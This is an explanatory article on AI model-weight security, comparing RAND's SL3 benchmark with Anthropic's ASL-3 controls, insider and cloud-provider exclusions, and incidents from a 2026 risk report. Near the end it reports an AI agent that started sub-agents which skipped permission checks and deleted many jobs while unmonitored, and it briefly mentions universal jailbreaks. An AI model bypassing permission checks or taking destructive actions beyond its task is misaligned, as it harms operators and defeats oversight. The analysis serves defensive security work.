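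The most demanding addition is a second independent layer of security. Each layer must protect the weights even if the other fails completely. For example, a company might have one layer that controls who can use the weights and another that limits what can leave the machines holding them. These layers are not independent if the same administrator account can turn off both.

For example, if a syndicate has a 10 percent chance of defeating each of two independent layers, its chance of defeating both is 1 percent. If it also has a 3 percent chance of getting an account that controls both, the total is about 4 percent, roughly four times as high. RAND wants testers to examine each layer on its own and to count the failure of either as a failure of the whole system. Otherwise a company could lose one layer without noticing, because the other was still keeping attackers out.

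These measures need more staff. RAND asks for a security team of at least 24 people or 5 percent of the company, whichever is larger. The minimum of 24 applies to companies with fewer than 480 employees, so the invented laboratory of 300 people would need 8 percent of its staff. The team's members should have experience from several leading organisations, and at least one should have worked hands-on with attacks at the level of capable states.

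### What Anthropic added in May 2025

Anthropic provided a detailed public example of going beyond the baseline when it moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3 in May 2025. It reported more than 100 new controls and described some of the main ones.

Staff who need access to the weights have to sign in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Their access ends automatically after a limited period. Company devices run only approved programs, a practice known as allowlisting. Scattered Spider often installs ordinary remote-control software, which would not run on such a device unless the company had approved it. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some code changes, and uses Claude to help with the routine ones.

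The egress limits were the most experimental part, and Anthropic called them "preliminary". It said it expected them "over time" to become low enough that stealing the weights without detection would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that low. Setting the limits had already been useful because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also said that its systems could block traffic when bandwidth use was unusual, so the control doesn't depend entirely on someone reading an alert.

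| | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | For example, under 1 percent of the weights a year from research servers | Preliminary, with no published figure |
| People with access | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the access | No published number |
| Second person | For code changes, new copies and other sensitive actions | For each employee's request for access to the weights, and some code changes |
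| Software on devices | Blocks known problem software | Allows only approved software |
| Decoys | Yes | Yes |
| Security staff | 24 people or 5 percent | 5.2 percent, including related roles |

Allowlisting goes further than SL3, since RAND doesn't call for a strict version until SL4. The staffing figures look almost identical, but Anthropic's 5.2 percent includes "security-adjacent" jobs, so they may not be. The biggest difference is how much an outsider can check. Someone with access to Anthropic's systems could measure them against a limit of 1 percent a year, but a reader of the company's report can't tell how long its egress limit would delay a thief.

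Anthropic's list of next steps began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls evidently didn't apply everywhere. Such exceptions are normal in a new security programme, but an attacker needs only one of them.

### Which attackers and insiders ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic included criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists and corporate spies among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. It left out state operations aimed specifically at the company, and roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks using zero-days.

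A gang such as ShinyHunters is probably still covered. It has used a zero-day and taken tens of millions of dollars in ransom, but it doesn't have the resources of a state. The boundary has become less clear since 2025, however. If AI lets ordinary gangs find zero-days cheaply, many more than ten groups may soon have the skills that only the excluded groups once had.

The exclusion of insiders matters more. ASL-3 covers what Anthropic calls "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It doesn't cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it for a limited time, even if they know little about hacking. It also excludes insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore covers an employee in the finance department but not a researcher who works with the weights every week, whereas RAND's SL3 covers both.

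Anthropic made this change in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Its record of changes shows that until May 14, 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company was concerned about many people using an unguarded model to help them make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much.

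This argument has a weakness, because one employee could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. The company couldn't withdraw a published model, whereas it can fix a jailbreak once it learns of one. In Anthropic's favour, such an employee may be very rare, and one who sold the weights privately would not give them to many people. The argument also concerns only catastrophic misuse. An employee who sold the weights to a competitor would seriously damage the company even if nobody used the model to make a weapon.

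The exclusion may make less difference in practice than on paper. A crime syndicate that takes over a researcher's account is still a criminal group, so ASL-3 should stop it. A researcher trying to steal the weights would use the same account, so the company needs most of the same limits and approvals in both cases. The main difference is that a real researcher can also explain a request convincingly, answer a colleague's questions and wait for the right moment.

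### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

AI developers often run their models in other companies' data centres, where some of the provider's staff may be able to reach the machines. RAND's SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, though it allows a developer to store them on a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. It would also require the provider's security to match the developer's.

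Critics of Anthropic's policy have argued online that its definition of a sophisticated insider leaves a large gap. The policy promises protection from corporate espionage, but not from sophisticated insiders. That exclusion could cover a cloud company's engineers and executives, because they may have access to systems that process the weights, or be able to get it. On this reading, hundreds of people who don't work for Anthropic, some of them at competing companies, could have both the opportunity and a motive to take its models.

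According to the ASL-3 report, Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-party code review, separation from other systems, protections against insiders, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. A cloud engineer acting alone should therefore face roughly the same obstacles as one of Anthropic's own engineers. Leaving someone out of the threat model means only that the company doesn't claim its defences would stop them.

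The answer is less convincing for senior people at the provider, who might be able to order changes to the controls. A contract and the threat of a lawsuit would probably deter most large companies, but these legal protections wouldn't prevent copying. Confidential computing could reduce how much the developer has to trust the provider. Until it is ready, the most useful evidence would come from outside testers who try a partner's controls with a cloud engineer's access. Anthropic could also settle part of the argument by stating which of a partner's employees its promise covers.

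### Anthropic's protections in 2026

The policy now in force keeps ASL-3 as a minimum for current models, but Anthropic no longer lists controls for future levels, an approach it found "overly rigid". It recommends much stronger security across the industry as models improve. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need something close to SL4 for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Its own plan for such a model promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

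Anthropic's recommendations cover insiders again for models that can automate AI research. It says even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not be able to do much more to cause a catastrophe, and the controls should apply to everyone up to the chief executive. Its own plan includes keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

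Anthropic's protections are still meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's reading of the company's report. Sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks remain out of scope, and Anthropic says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently stop them.

The report's ten controls still include egress limits, two-party approval, allowlisting and hardware keys, along with hourly sign-in checks for powerful cloud accounts and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Anthropic blacked out the caveats for six of the ten, and ai.rud.is points out that readers can't tell which six. The secrecy is reasonable because a published list of exceptions would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the exceptions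 are trivial or serious.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because the company keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to get a model's abilities without its safeguards.

Two incidents in the same report involved people and programs that already had some legitimate access. In one, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody reached any weights. The contractors were insiders at a supplier, and the case shows that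 the people a company trusts can extend well beyond its own staff.

In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it wasn't monitoring any of the agents. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared, whereas a program that copied files would have left no such sign. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic's automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all AI use on its sensitive clusters.
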